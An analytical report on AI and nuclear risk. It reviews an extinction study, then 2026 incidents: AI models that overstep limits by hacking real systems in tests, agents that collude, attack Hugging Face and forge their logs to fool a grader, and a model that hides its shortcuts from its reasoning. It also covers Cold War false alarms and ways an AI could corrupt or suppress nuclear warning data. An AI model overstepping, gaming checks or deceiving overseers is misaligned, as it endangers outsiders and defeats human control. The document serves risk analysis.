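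The most hostile motive would be a wish to kill everyone. Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon tested whether an AI could do it in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025 by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation long known for its work on nuclear strategy. Vermeer explained the study to general readers in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

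The researchers started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. They based the hypothesis on the fact that people are numerous, adaptable and spread over the whole planet. They examined three ways an AI might try to overcome these obstacles: nuclear war, engineered diseases and malicious geoengineering (deliberate changes to the climate). This method examines what is physically possible and what an AI would need, but doesn't produce a probability.

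According to the study, an AI would need four things to succeed:

- the objective of causing extinction;
- control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade people to help it, and to hide what it was doing for long enough;
- the ability to survive without people to maintain it.

An AI that lacked any one of the four would fail, but the researchers thought people might build an AI with all of them, by accident or on purpose.

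They judged nuclear weapons unlikely to cause human extinction even if an AI could detonate all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. People are too widely dispersed for the explosions to reach everyone, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all usable farmland. Fires in the places with the most to burn would put less material into the atmosphere than the asteroid impact that probably killed off the dinosaurs. Some people would survive and could rebuild. They found the other two scenarios harder to dismiss.

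Extinction is such a demanding standard that a war that killed a billion people would not meet it, and neither would any nuclear war that a president or prime minister has reason to worry about. The Sociable's summary of the report noted an accompanying warning that an AI with access to critical systems and the power to make decisions could still cause considerable devastation. The study is good evidence that nuclear weapons alone would not be enough for an AI trying to cause extinction, but it does not settle whether an AI with some other goal would raise the risk of their use.

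The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit that works on threats to human survival, published a reply the following month. It argued that an AI would not need to kill everyone to take control of the world, and that people would probably never regain control once they had lost it. The AI could then take as long as it liked to kill them. It might order one part of the population to kill another, or have a small group build weapons under a false pretext. The Observatory cited historical genocides as proof that a ruler with enough control can destroy a population even with simple technology.

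This is a fair criticism of treating extinction as a question of whether people could survive a single attack. It also weakens the requirement that an AI be able to operate without human maintainers, since people under its control could do the maintenance. But the reply assumes that the AI already has this control. The difficult part is gaining it over nine nuclear-armed states and everyone else, and genocides show only what rulers can do with power they already hold.

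The reply implies a weaker motive for nuclear war. An AI that planned to rule would want factories and workers intact, so destroying the world's industry would defeat its purpose. It might still value nuclear threats, or a war that crippled the states most able to resist it.

### What models did in 2026

These arguments do not establish which motives real systems are likely to have. Incidents and tests in 2026 provide some evidence, but interpreting it requires distinguishing three kinds of behaviour that people often confuse.

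Recklessness means pursuing a task while disregarding harm that a system has good reason to expect. Deception means acting to mislead a person or an automated check. Hostility means aiming to harm people or deprive them of control, either for its own sake or as part of a plan. An AI could cause a nuclear crisis through recklessness alone, as a side effect of its task. To distract, threaten or divide governments on purpose, it would need a plan directed against people and would normally have to deceive them.

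#### Anthropic's four incidents

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into real systems. Anthropic found them in July 2026 by searching about 141,000 records of security tests. A fourth turned up in August. A wider search of about 481 million records found nothing else as severe.

In the tests, a model had to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve hidden text. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but they did, because an outside partner had set up the tests wrongly. The AI company had switched off its usual safeguards against hacking, as is normal for such tests.

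The four cases differed in what the models seemed to understand:

- Claude Mythos 5 decided to plant malicious software in the public repository from which most users of the programming language Python install their packages. It spent most of the session trying to register an account, and at one point looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. Fifteen outside systems installed the software, and the model used a password leaked by one of them to enter a security company's live database.
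- Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company with the same name as the fictional target. It recognised that the company was real, assumed that the exercise included it, copied user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An unreleased research model tested whether its surroundings were real, wrongly concluded that it was on a complete replica of the internet, and broke into other organisations' accounts. It stopped when it realised its mistake.
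- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to find a way to abandon its task.

Anthropic at first thought these cases were closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. In a longer assessment in September, it concluded instead that the models had acted recklessly and had reasoned in a biased way, playing down evidence that would have obliged them to stop.

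The experiments on Mythos 5 are the best part of this evidence. Researchers showed fresh copies of the model the data it had received during the incident, one piece at a time. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system, but during the incident the model had clearly said so about only 1% of them. The researchers then replayed the moment when the model committed to the attack, adding stronger hints that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model remarked that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, yet it went ahead with the attack about as often as before.

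Telling the AI plainly that the machine was live on the public internet stopped it from using the planned route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped the AI 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns since.

This is strong evidence of recklessness, but less clearly evidence of deception. Mythos 5 was more likely to admit possible harm when the researchers described its answer as a private note that operators would not read, but the rate rose only from 13% to 27%. Some of its answers also contradicted one another. The company found no attempt to hide what the models had done, no cooperation between copies and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes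 a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute reported unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 in a test where the institute had deliberately given it internet access.

Nuclear forces rehearse attacks constantly, so an AI system working with them could also mistake a real situation for a simulation. If it decided too readily that it was in an exercise, it might send data or take steps that it would otherwise have withheld. A clear label on every live system would help, but the replays suggest that hints would not be enough and that the label might have to be repeated.

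#### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents on hacking tasks, an estimated 30 to 40% of which were impossible to solve in the intended way. The agents were supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a message board that other agents had improvised, and together they sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI studying the records.

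Most of the agents had already worked out how to calculate the answers to their tasks, but they believed that an automated marker would read their records and disqualify any agent that had cheated. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the marker worked, not because they had any interest in the company itself. They recognised that this was outside their instructions and unethical, and did it anyway. OpenAI was not in fact using a marker that read the records, so an agent could have passed by submitting its calculated answer.

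This case supports a finding of deception much better than the Anthropic incidents do. Agents developed a way to make their records show one command while they ran another, and about 7% of the records contained such fakes. All the fakes the investigators noticed were small tests. Where agents explained their purpose, it was to fool the automated marker, never a person. That difference matters, but it is only slightly reassuring because people would have read the same records.

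It is also the clearest example so far of harm as a side effect. An outside company suffered a serious attack because hundreds of agents were trying to get a better mark. If the clue had seemed to be in a satellite operator's network, the same reasoning might have led them to attack that network. Some agents also ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing, because the results would help the others. An AI made up of many copies may be less protective of any one copy, or of the computers it runs on, than the infrastructure objection suggests.

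The investigators relied heavily on an OpenAI model to read the records, and it was one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They could not rule out that it misled them or that they missed subtler fakes. The investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done something much worse in other circumstances.

Neither company's incidents are evidence of hostility. The agents treated outsiders' systems as things to use, and nobody found a plan to hurt people or take power from them. The motives that involve distracting, threatening or dividing governments are therefore still supported only by argument. The side-effect motive is supported by real behaviour, although at a scale far below that of a nuclear crisis.

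#### Testing for sabotage

A model with hostile plans might hide them, so developers also test for sabotage directly. In October, Dragan and Popa (2026) reported in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that Google had done this with Gemini 4 Argon. The model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to do so, but in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

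This is evidence against hostility, at least in the situations that Google tested. The evidence would be weaker if the model could tell it was being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) says one limit of its own assessment is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

Google also described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as a reason not to penalise what models write in their reasoning. Investigators of both the Anthropic and the OpenAI incidents relied on such reasoning to work out what the models were trying to do, so a similar mistake elsewhere could make a hostile system look merely careless.

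Anthropic's risk report argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low, partly because the company's models were unlikely to be capable of much in secret. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk if it existed.

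The reviewers did a fairly light review, based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to block publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions. If the reviewers are right, the present reassurance comes largely from what models cannot yet do, and it will weaken as models improve, even if their motives stay the same.

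## What past nuclear false alarms show

Since 1960, nuclear warning systems have repeatedly reported attacks that were not happening. None of these false alarms involved an AI, and as far as anyone knows, nobody caused one on purpose. They are still the best real evidence of how people respond when false information enters a warning system, because officers, and in a few cases leaders or their closest aides, had only minutes to decide whether to believe it.

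The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 are the best documented. Congress investigated them, and the National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University, later obtained many of the secret memos. Accounts of the Soviet and Russian alarms depend much more on interviews and memoirs.

### How common the alarms were

In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) described three levels of emergency conference in the American warning system. Officers held a missile display conference to examine a signal that might be a missile. If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people and started steps to protect American forces. A missile attack conference would bring in the president.

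| Conferences | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

Possible threats came up almost twice a week, and officers took the matter to the second level four times in 18 months. Most of the routine conferences had harmless physical causes. A satellite that detects the heat of rocket motors also detects other heat, and a sensor sensitive enough never to miss a launch will report many things that are not launches. Separately, NORAD's spokesmen estimated that faulty computers or communications equipment sent out false information two or three times a year. Nobody had kept records of those failures before June 1980.

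Sorting false signals from real ones was therefore ordinary work, and some alarms were easy to dismiss. On 21 June 1978, a computer error at one radar led to a seven-minute threat assessment conference. William Odom, then military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, noted in *Daily Report Item* (Odom, 1978) that an attack had looked very unlikely from the start, because that radar came near the end of the warning sequence and other sensors should have detected the missiles first.

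Marshal Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, also worried that the people handling false alarms had become too used to them. In 1979 he wrote of a "complacency about handling them that disturbs me", as quoted in *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (Burr, 2012), a collection of declassified files.

### Real objects that looked like missiles

In October 1960, a new American radar at Thule, in Greenland, picked up echoes from the moon, and the system reported a missile attack. Burr, drawing on a secret history written for the Pentagon in 1975, writes that officers quickly understood the report was false. An echo from the moon takes about two and a half seconds to return, far longer than one from a missile, and the radar's designers had not allowed for such a long delay. Later accounts often add that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York for a United Nations meeting, which made a Soviet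 attack on North America hard to believe.

A more frightening case of the same kind happened on 3 October 1979. At four in the morning, the Pentagon's command centre put Odom on a conference call. One of three radars on the West Coast had reported "with high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) told Brzezinski that it was chilling to wonder "how to use the remaining four or five minutes". Under the rules, the duty officer should have started a higher-level call that included Brzezinski and the defense secretary. He considered doing so but did not, because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing.

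Waiting for the predicted impact reliably shows whether a warning is real, but it doesn't help a leader who wants to launch before the attack lands. Waiting was tolerable in this case because the report concerned a single missile heading for open water.

Investigators never fully agreed on what the radar had detected. Hart and Goldwater said it was a rocket body falling out of orbit. But two days after the alarm, Odom wrote in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* (1979) that further work had made a falling Soviet object seem less likely, and that the software should have been able to recognise one anyway.

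Real missile launches could also cause false alarms. In March 1980 the Soviet Union launched four submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands for troop training. American sensors detected them correctly, but the predicted landing area for one included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) records that the conference that followed was over in five minutes.

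### Exercise data on live screens

On 9 November 1979, the screens at NORAD's command post in Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, showed a massive Soviet attack. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. NORAD had been testing its computers with a simulated attack, and data from the simulation had entered the live system.

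Harold Brown, the defense secretary, explained the incident to Carter in a memo attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). The staff at Cheyenne Mountain could not tell at once that the attack was fake, so they began the procedures for a real one. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon, who received some sensor data over direct links that bypassed NORAD's computers, noticed something wrong within 60 seconds. The display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles, but the radars were working normally and showed none, and the satellites had not detected any launches. Brown wrote that a threat assessment conference ruled the alarm false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives the time from the data's appearance to NORAD's formal assessment as eight minutes.

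At least ten fighter aircraft took off in response, and so did the president's airborne command post, without the president on board. Accounts differ on whether the nuclear forces reacted. Brown told Carter in a memo that nobody had activated a nuclear-armed aircraft or raised the alert level of any nuclear force. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) says that missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their planes. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* says only that the underground control centres for the Minuteman missiles received a preliminary warning. A warning could have reached the missile crews without anyone ordering a higher alert, which would explain part of the difference. The claim about bomber crews is harder to reconcile with Brown's memo. Bomber crews did go to their planes during the June 1980 alarms, and later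 writers may have merged the two incidents.

Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. Burr calls this a distortion, and the official investigation did not establish it. After four months of tests, Hartinger (1980), the commander of NORAD, told the head of the Air Force that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had been at fault.

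Brown had assured Carter that this kind of accident could not happen again, because nobody could now connect the test computer to the main system without advance coordination and warning. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes two cases in March 1980 in which test data entered the system as real data. On 5 March the computer at a new radar matched a simulated target to a real one. On 6 March an operator in Australia, following a mistaken instruction, put a switch in the wrong position. Officers recognised both errors immediately. Everyone taking part in the second test had received 72 hours' notice, so the new rule made the mistake harmless even though it didn't keep the test data out.

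NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing, but its superiors had refused for lack of money. It eventually got a whole separate test site, which cost $16 million according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditors.

### The faulty chip of June 1980

NORAD continuously sent a message to the other command posts to prove that the lines were working. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. In late May 1980, a faulty 46-cent computer chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos at random.

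In the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Defense Secretary Brown gave President Carter a timed account of the false alarms. On 28 May, the display at Strategic Air Command (SAC) showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and nobody acted. Early on 3 June it showed two missiles and then 200. Within two minutes SAC had ordered its bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. Six minutes after the first false display that day, SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles. After twelve minutes the Pentagon's screen began to show 200, and soon afterwards 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly already landed. The threat assessment conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display, and SAC stood its crews down a minute later.

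NORAD's own screens never showed any of these missiles, because its displays received their data by a route that avoided the faulty part. When SAC telephoned, NORAD's staff replied that they had no sign of a launch. Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, for three reasons:

- the satellites and radars had detected nothing;
- the numbers did not develop in the way a real attack would;
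- different command posts were seeing different attacks.

The response continued after the officers had stopped believing the alarm. The Pentagon's duty officer called the threat assessment conference partly to make sure everyone knew there was no attack, but under standing procedures such a conference also required the Pacific Command's airborne command post to prepare for take-off. The aircraft took off after NORAD had confirmed there was no threat. The president's command aircraft taxied into position but stayed on the ground, according to a White House fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) circulated.

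NORAD then installed an automatic check to catch the error. On 6 June the error came back, the check missed it, and SAC's crews started their engines again. Hart and Goldwater explain that NORAD had returned its computers to their 3 June setup to reproduce the fault. But in July, Brown told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspected chip fail again in tests. Both statements could be true if the fault was intermittent. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), a reconstruction from the declassified documents, notes other differences between the accounts, including over how serious 6 June was. GAO lists a threat assessment conference that day, but Brown's memo mentions only a missile display conference, which supports the senators' lower count.

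Senators Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States could "in no way" be said to have been close to unleashing nuclear war. They defended SAC's order to start bomber engines as prudent, because the aircraft would have had only a few minutes to escape a real attack. In 1985 GAO told Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The two judgments are compatible, since starting a bomber's engines falls far short of launching a missile.

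In a well-known story told by Robert Gates, later the defense secretary, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from telephoning the president to report an all-out attack when he learned in a third call that other sensors showed nothing. Burr and Inter Press Service's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) date the calls to November 1979, while Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, dates them to 3 June 1980. Gates mentions exercise tapes, which suggests November. But June seems more likely, because that alarm began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington and SAC's screens showed 200 and 2,020 missiles that night, close to the figures Gates gives.

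### The Soviet satellite alarm of 1983

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the command centre for the Soviet Union's warning satellites, south of Moscow. The system reported one missile launch from the United States, then four more. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. The sensor had picked up sunlight reflected from high clouds. UPI (2019) and Inter Press Service both describe the incident as one of the closest calls of the Cold War.

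In interviews years later, Petrov gave several reasons for his decision. He thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, he did not trust the new satellite system, and the ground radars had not confirmed the warning. He also called the decision a gut feeling and put the odds that he was right at about even. He made his report within minutes, but the radars could detect a missile only later in its flight, so he had to wait longer to know that he was right.

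People still disagree about how much depended on Petrov. When an American group honoured him at the United Nations in 2006, Russia's mission responded that no single person could have started or prevented a nuclear war, because a decision to launch needed confirmation from several systems. Bruce Blair, a former US launch officer, thought the Soviet system at the time was geared to expect an attack and retaliate very quickly. No public Soviet document settles the question. Petrov had no authority to launch anything, and his superiors would probably have waited for radar confirmation. But if he had reported a real attack, the report would have used up several of the few minutes leaders had to decide, and no one can know how they would have interpreted it.

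This alarm came at a more dangerous time than the other best-known ones. In June 1983 the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, had warned an American envoy that the two countries were moving towards nuclear war through "miscalculation", according to notes published by the National Security Archive (2013). Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) describes a secret US review from 1990, which concluded that the United States might have inadvertently put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger" in 1983.

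### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from the Norwegian island of Andøya to study the northern lights. The rocket looked to Russian radar operators like a missile from an American submarine. Norway had notified Russia weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crews.

Inter Press Service lists the incident as a false warning because the alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin. The next day Yeltsin said that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Within minutes, the radars tracking the rocket showed that it would come down well away from Russia. It landed near Svalbard, in the Arctic, about 24 minutes after launch.

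If Yeltsin's account is accurate, this alarm went further than any of the others, because it reached someone with launch authority while the rocket was still in the air. There is good evidence that it reached Russia's top leadership, but hardly any that Yeltsin seriously considered a launch. Some analysts say no leader has come closer to ordering a launch by mistake. Sceptics reply that the briefcase comes on automatically at a certain alert level, that one rocket does not look like an attack by a country with thousands, and that relations with Washington were fairly good. Some Russians suspected Yeltsin of dramatising the event to distract from his war in Chechnya.

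The radar in this case correctly detected and located a real rocket, but the operators had no document identifying the rocket.

### Why the alarms went no further

In most of these cases false data entered at one point, and people could compare them with data that had come another way. The direct links from the sensors exposed the exercise data in about a minute. A telephone call to NORAD, whose screens used a different route, undermined the June alarms. A second radar saw nothing off Oregon, and Soviet ground radars saw nothing in 1983. (Dual phenomenology turns this habit into a formal rule.)

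People also asked why an enemy would attack in that way or at that time. Petrov doubted that anyone would start a war with five missiles. Wright thinks low tension helped officers be sceptical in November 1979, and points out that the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan within months. This check needs no equipment, but it is weakest in a crisis, when the enemy has a reason to attack.

Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist who studied these alarms, argued that officials were too confident. In Burr's summary of his argument, officers might have been jumpier and gone further if the false data had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious confrontation. Sagan also found that false warnings occurred during the Cuban missile crisis. On 28 October 1962, a radar station in New Jersey was running a test tape of a missile launch from Cuba when a satellite came over the horizon. The operators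 reported that a missile was about to hit Florida, and the alarm ended only when nothing exploded.

The record particularly supports Sagan's point that repairs were less reliable than people. Brown thought he had eliminated one cause in November 1979, but it recurred the following March. Hartinger wrote of "stringent safeguards" that month, eleven weeks before the chip failed. NORAD's first fix for the chip did not work either. Officers noticed the error each time. Brown came to rely on them to do so, and told Carter to expect another false alert from some unrelated fault.

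American officers could not control how the Soviets saw an American alarm. After the 1979 incident, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, dismissed the letter as the start of a propaganda campaign. But in June 1980, when journalists asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet officers might detect an American alert and raise their own, one official would say only that he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

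### What a record without a war can show

No false alarm has led to the use of a nuclear weapon. This record is reassuring, but it is weaker evidence of a low chance of failure than it might seem. If each serious alarm has the same chance *p* of ending in war, independently of the others, the chance that *n* alarms in a row pass safely is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

GAO's list includes five threat assessment conferences. Even if each such alarm had a 45% chance of leading to war, all five would pass safely about 5% of the time, so by the usual statistical standard these cases cannot rule out any chance below 45%. Counting all 147 missile display conferences about possible threats instead lowers that limit to 2%. Nobody believes the true chance was near 45%, but the limit depends heavily on what one counts as an alarm. Even a very small chance would matter at the rate of 1979 and 1980, when there were about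 98 possible threats a year. A one in 10,000 chance of war from each would add up to roughly a 1% chance every year.

Survivorship bias weakens the inference further, because people can study past false alarms only if they are alive, and they are more likely to be alive if none of the alarms led to nuclear war. If *p*, the chance that a false alarm leads to nuclear war, is 1%, the chance of getting through ten alarms without one is about 90%. If *p* is 20%, that chance is about 11%. A clean record is therefore about eight times as likely at the lower value, which would normally make it evidence that *p* is low. But if any nuclear war would kill everyone who might study the record, the survivors would find a clean record at either value and could not use it to tell which was correct.

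Survivorship weakens the evidence from the clean record but does not make it worthless. If RAND's researchers are right that a nuclear war would leave survivors, some of them would presumably remember how it began. If half the histories with a nuclear war left someone to study it, the clean record would favour the safer world by a factor of about five.

How far each alarm progressed is better evidence than the final outcome, because investigators can examine each step. They know, for example, that the first fix for the chip failed and that the direct sensor links worked. Even this evidence is incomplete. Brown wanted to pursue the repairs "with a minimum of publicity", and the public did not learn of the 28 May 1980 alarm for more than 30 years. Very little is known about false alarms in China, India or Pakistan, or about most of those in the Soviet Union.

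### From accidents to deception

The accidents show that false data can have an effect without being very convincing. Random twos on a screen got bomber crews to start their engines in less than two minutes. Strategic Air Command had designed its procedures to protect the aircraft first and check the data afterwards. A misaligned AI trying only to make a nuclear force look more threatening to a rival might need people to believe a false warning only briefly.

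Past false alarms are much weaker evidence about whether a deliberate deception could lead to a launch than about whether an accident could. In June 1980, the numbers on the displays didn't fit a plausible attack, command posts received conflicting information, and working sensors showed no missiles. All three clues were there because the alarm came from a broken chip and not from a planned deception. Petrov's reasoning about motive worked because reflected sunlight happened to look like an implausibly small attack. An AI with enough access could avoid leaving such clues. It could also time its deception for a crisis, whereas most of the accidents happened in quiet periods simply because most periods are quiet.

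The exercise data of November 1979 come closest to a designed deception. Someone had written the scenario to look like a real Soviet attack, and trained staff could not tell the difference from the display alone. Officers elsewhere recognized it as false in about a minute because the satellites and radars showed no such attack. This is evidence that a realistic display is not enough to deceive the officers who check it, and that a deceiver would also have to corrupt the other sources or persuade people to ignore them. But nobody designed the simulation to defeat those checks, so the incident shows little about how well they would work against an opponent who knew about them.

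Engineers could not reproduce the 1979 failure in tests, and as of July 1980 they could not reproduce the suspected chip's fault either. So when engineers cannot reproduce a false alarm, that is not reliable evidence of deception, and investigators might mistake a false alarm caused by a deceptive AI for another accident.

The historical cases also provide almost no evidence about the opposite deception, in which an AI hides a real attack. Nobody has ever attacked the United States or the Soviet Union with nuclear missiles, so no officer in either country has had to recognise such an attack while the warning screens showed no missiles. Brown worried that repeated false alarms could lead people to ignore a real alarm. Hart and Goldwater asked whether controllers who handled bad data well could have coped with a real attack that followed it.

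## Deliberately corrupted warning data

Corrupted warning data is false or altered information about an attack. The corruption is deliberate if a person or an AI causes it in order to change what the recipients believe or do.

### Where the falsehood enters

Deliberate corruption can take several forms, depending on where the information stops being true.

Somebody can create a false signal by staging a heat source or a radio signal that resembles a missile's. The sensor works properly and detects what was staged. The Norwegian rocket of 1995 produced a false signal by accident. Engineers who inspected the sensor afterwards would find no fault, so the best check is a different kind of sensor.

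Data can also change after a sensor collects it. A radar may detect nothing while a computer or communications link further along reports missiles, as happened when a chip failed in June 1980. Anyone who compares the report with the sensor's own record can see that the report is false.

An AI that combines, or "fuses", evidence from many sources could write a misleading summary while all the raw data remain correct. Suppose a satellite registers an ambiguous flash, the radars detect nothing, and an intelligence report describes missile crews returning from leave. The AI reports a probable launch and attributes the lack of radar detections to maintenance. Its summary may even include all three pieces of evidence. None of the Cold War false alarms happened this way, because no machine then wrote an interpretation of the evidence.

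An AI could suppress a true warning by deleting it, delaying it until it was too late, or burying it among trivial alerts. Discrediting the warning could work as well as deleting it. Some specialists whom Shaw and colleagues interviewed feared a campaign to make a president doubt reports of a real attack. An AI that wanted to prevent nuclear war, perhaps to protect its data centres, might find suppressing warnings more useful than inventing them. If it hid every alarm in a crisis, nobody would launch because of a false one, but a country under real attack would have no warning.

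| Form | Access it requires | What stays correct |
|---|---|---|
| False signals | Equipment that the sensor can observe or receive signals from; no network access | The sensor, the links and the software |
| Altered data | A place in the computers or links between the sensor and the command post | The sensor's own record |
| Misleading summary | Control of the fusion software, its training data or its updates | The raw data |
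| Suppression | Any of the above, on every channel that would carry the warning | Whatever the deceiver could not reach |

An AI that exists only as software would have difficulty staging false signals, because it would need people or machines to build and position the equipment. To alter warning data, it would have to break into a protected network or already be deployed there. If a state had installed a misaligned AI to summarise the data, a misleading summary would be the easiest method, because the AI would already have all the access it needed.

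### How a planner differs from a fault

A person or an AI planning to corrupt warning data can, unlike a broken chip, wait for a crisis, when officers may need less evidence to believe an alarm. The appendix to *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013), drawing on a book by Bruce Blair, reports that NORAD gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence, meaning the general judgment of how likely an attack was. If any two pointed to an attack, NORAD could report high confidence. In a severe crisis the intelligence would already point to an attack, so a warning from one type of sensor would be enough for high confidence. NORAD also feared sabotage, and in a crisis it would treat the unexplained loss of a sensor as a sign of attack.

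Russian procedures also appear to have changed in a crisis. A missile-attack signal could go out based on radar data alone, though the criteria for identifying targets might be stricter and the tracking time longer. These accounts come from old sources, and either country may have changed its rules since.

A planner can also make the false data match what officers expect of a real attack, for example by showing a full-scale first strike instead of the five missiles that Petrov doubted in 1983.

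The greatest advantage of an AI planning to fake an attack warning would be its ability to corrupt both the warning and the data used to check it. In 1987 the physicist Ashton Carter, later US defense secretary, argued that redundant sensors were very unlikely to give false reports together unless they shared a way of failing (summarized in notes from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2018). An actor that controlled the data from all the sensors could make them give matching false reports, even if they would otherwise fail independently.

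Falsifying several warning channels at once would be difficult, because each additional channel is another opportunity for discovery. Suppose an AI had an independent 80% chance of falsifying each channel unnoticed. It would get past five channels only about a third of the time. It would also have to keep all five false pictures consistent while officers telephoned the radar sites, and the deception would be exposed once the predicted warheads failed to arrive. Unlike a technical fault, however, an AI could abandon an attempt that was going badly and try again later.

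### How much an alarm should change a belief

Bayes' rule is the standard method for calculating how much new evidence should change a belief. Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck applied it to nuclear warning in *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* (1995). They pointed out that the probabilities may be based on so little evidence that they are "fuzzy", which leaves open how a prudent leader should use them. The numbers in the following example are illustrative.

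Suppose that a sensor detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm in one hour out of every 10,000, or slightly less than once a year.

Let *a* be the chance of an attack in a given hour before the sensor reports anything, which statisticians call the prior. Let *d* be the chance that the sensor detects a real attack, and *f* the chance of a false alarm in an hour without one. When the alarm sounds, the chance that an attack is under way is

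*da* / (*da* + *f*(1 − *a*)).

The fraction is true alarms divided by all alarms. The prior might be 1 in 10 million per hour in a quiet period and 1 in 1,000 in a severe crisis. In the last column, a hidden deceiver raises the false-alarm rate in the crisis to 1 in 100.

| | Quiet period | Crisis | Crisis with a hidden deceiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours considered | 10 million | 1 million | 1 million |
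| True alarms | about 1 | 990 | 990 |
| False alarms | about 1,000 | about 100 | about 9,990 |
| Chance that an alarm is real | about 0.1% | about 91% | about 9% |

The sensor is equally accurate in the first two columns. An alarm that officers should almost certainly dismiss in a quiet week should be believed in a crisis, purely because an attack was already more likely before the alarm sounded.

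When the deceiver is active, the true chance falls to 9%, but officials still believe it is 91%. They did the arithmetic correctly, using a false-alarm rate from years of records in which the deceiver did nothing, and they have no reason to think the rate has changed.

Officials could allow for the possibility of a deceiver. If they thought there was a one in ten chance that this deceiver was active, they would put the chance of a real attack at about 48%. But they would then doubt a genuine alarm just as much.

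A prior of 1 in 1,000 per hour is very high. Over the 13 days of the Cuban missile crisis, it would imply about a 27% chance of an attack. With a prior of 1 in 100,000, an alarm would mean only a 9% chance of attack even without a deceiver. The example therefore applies to the worst hours of a crisis. The deceiver would also cause about three false alarms in 13 days, and officials would probably stop trusting the sensor after the first, so the first alarm is the deceiver's best opportunity.

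A leader who is 91% sure that an attack is under way may still decide not to launch. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler wanted to estimate how often leaders in a US–Russian crisis would launch after a mistaken warning had reached the highest level. They found no applicable historical case, so in their model they treated every value from zero to 100% as equally likely.

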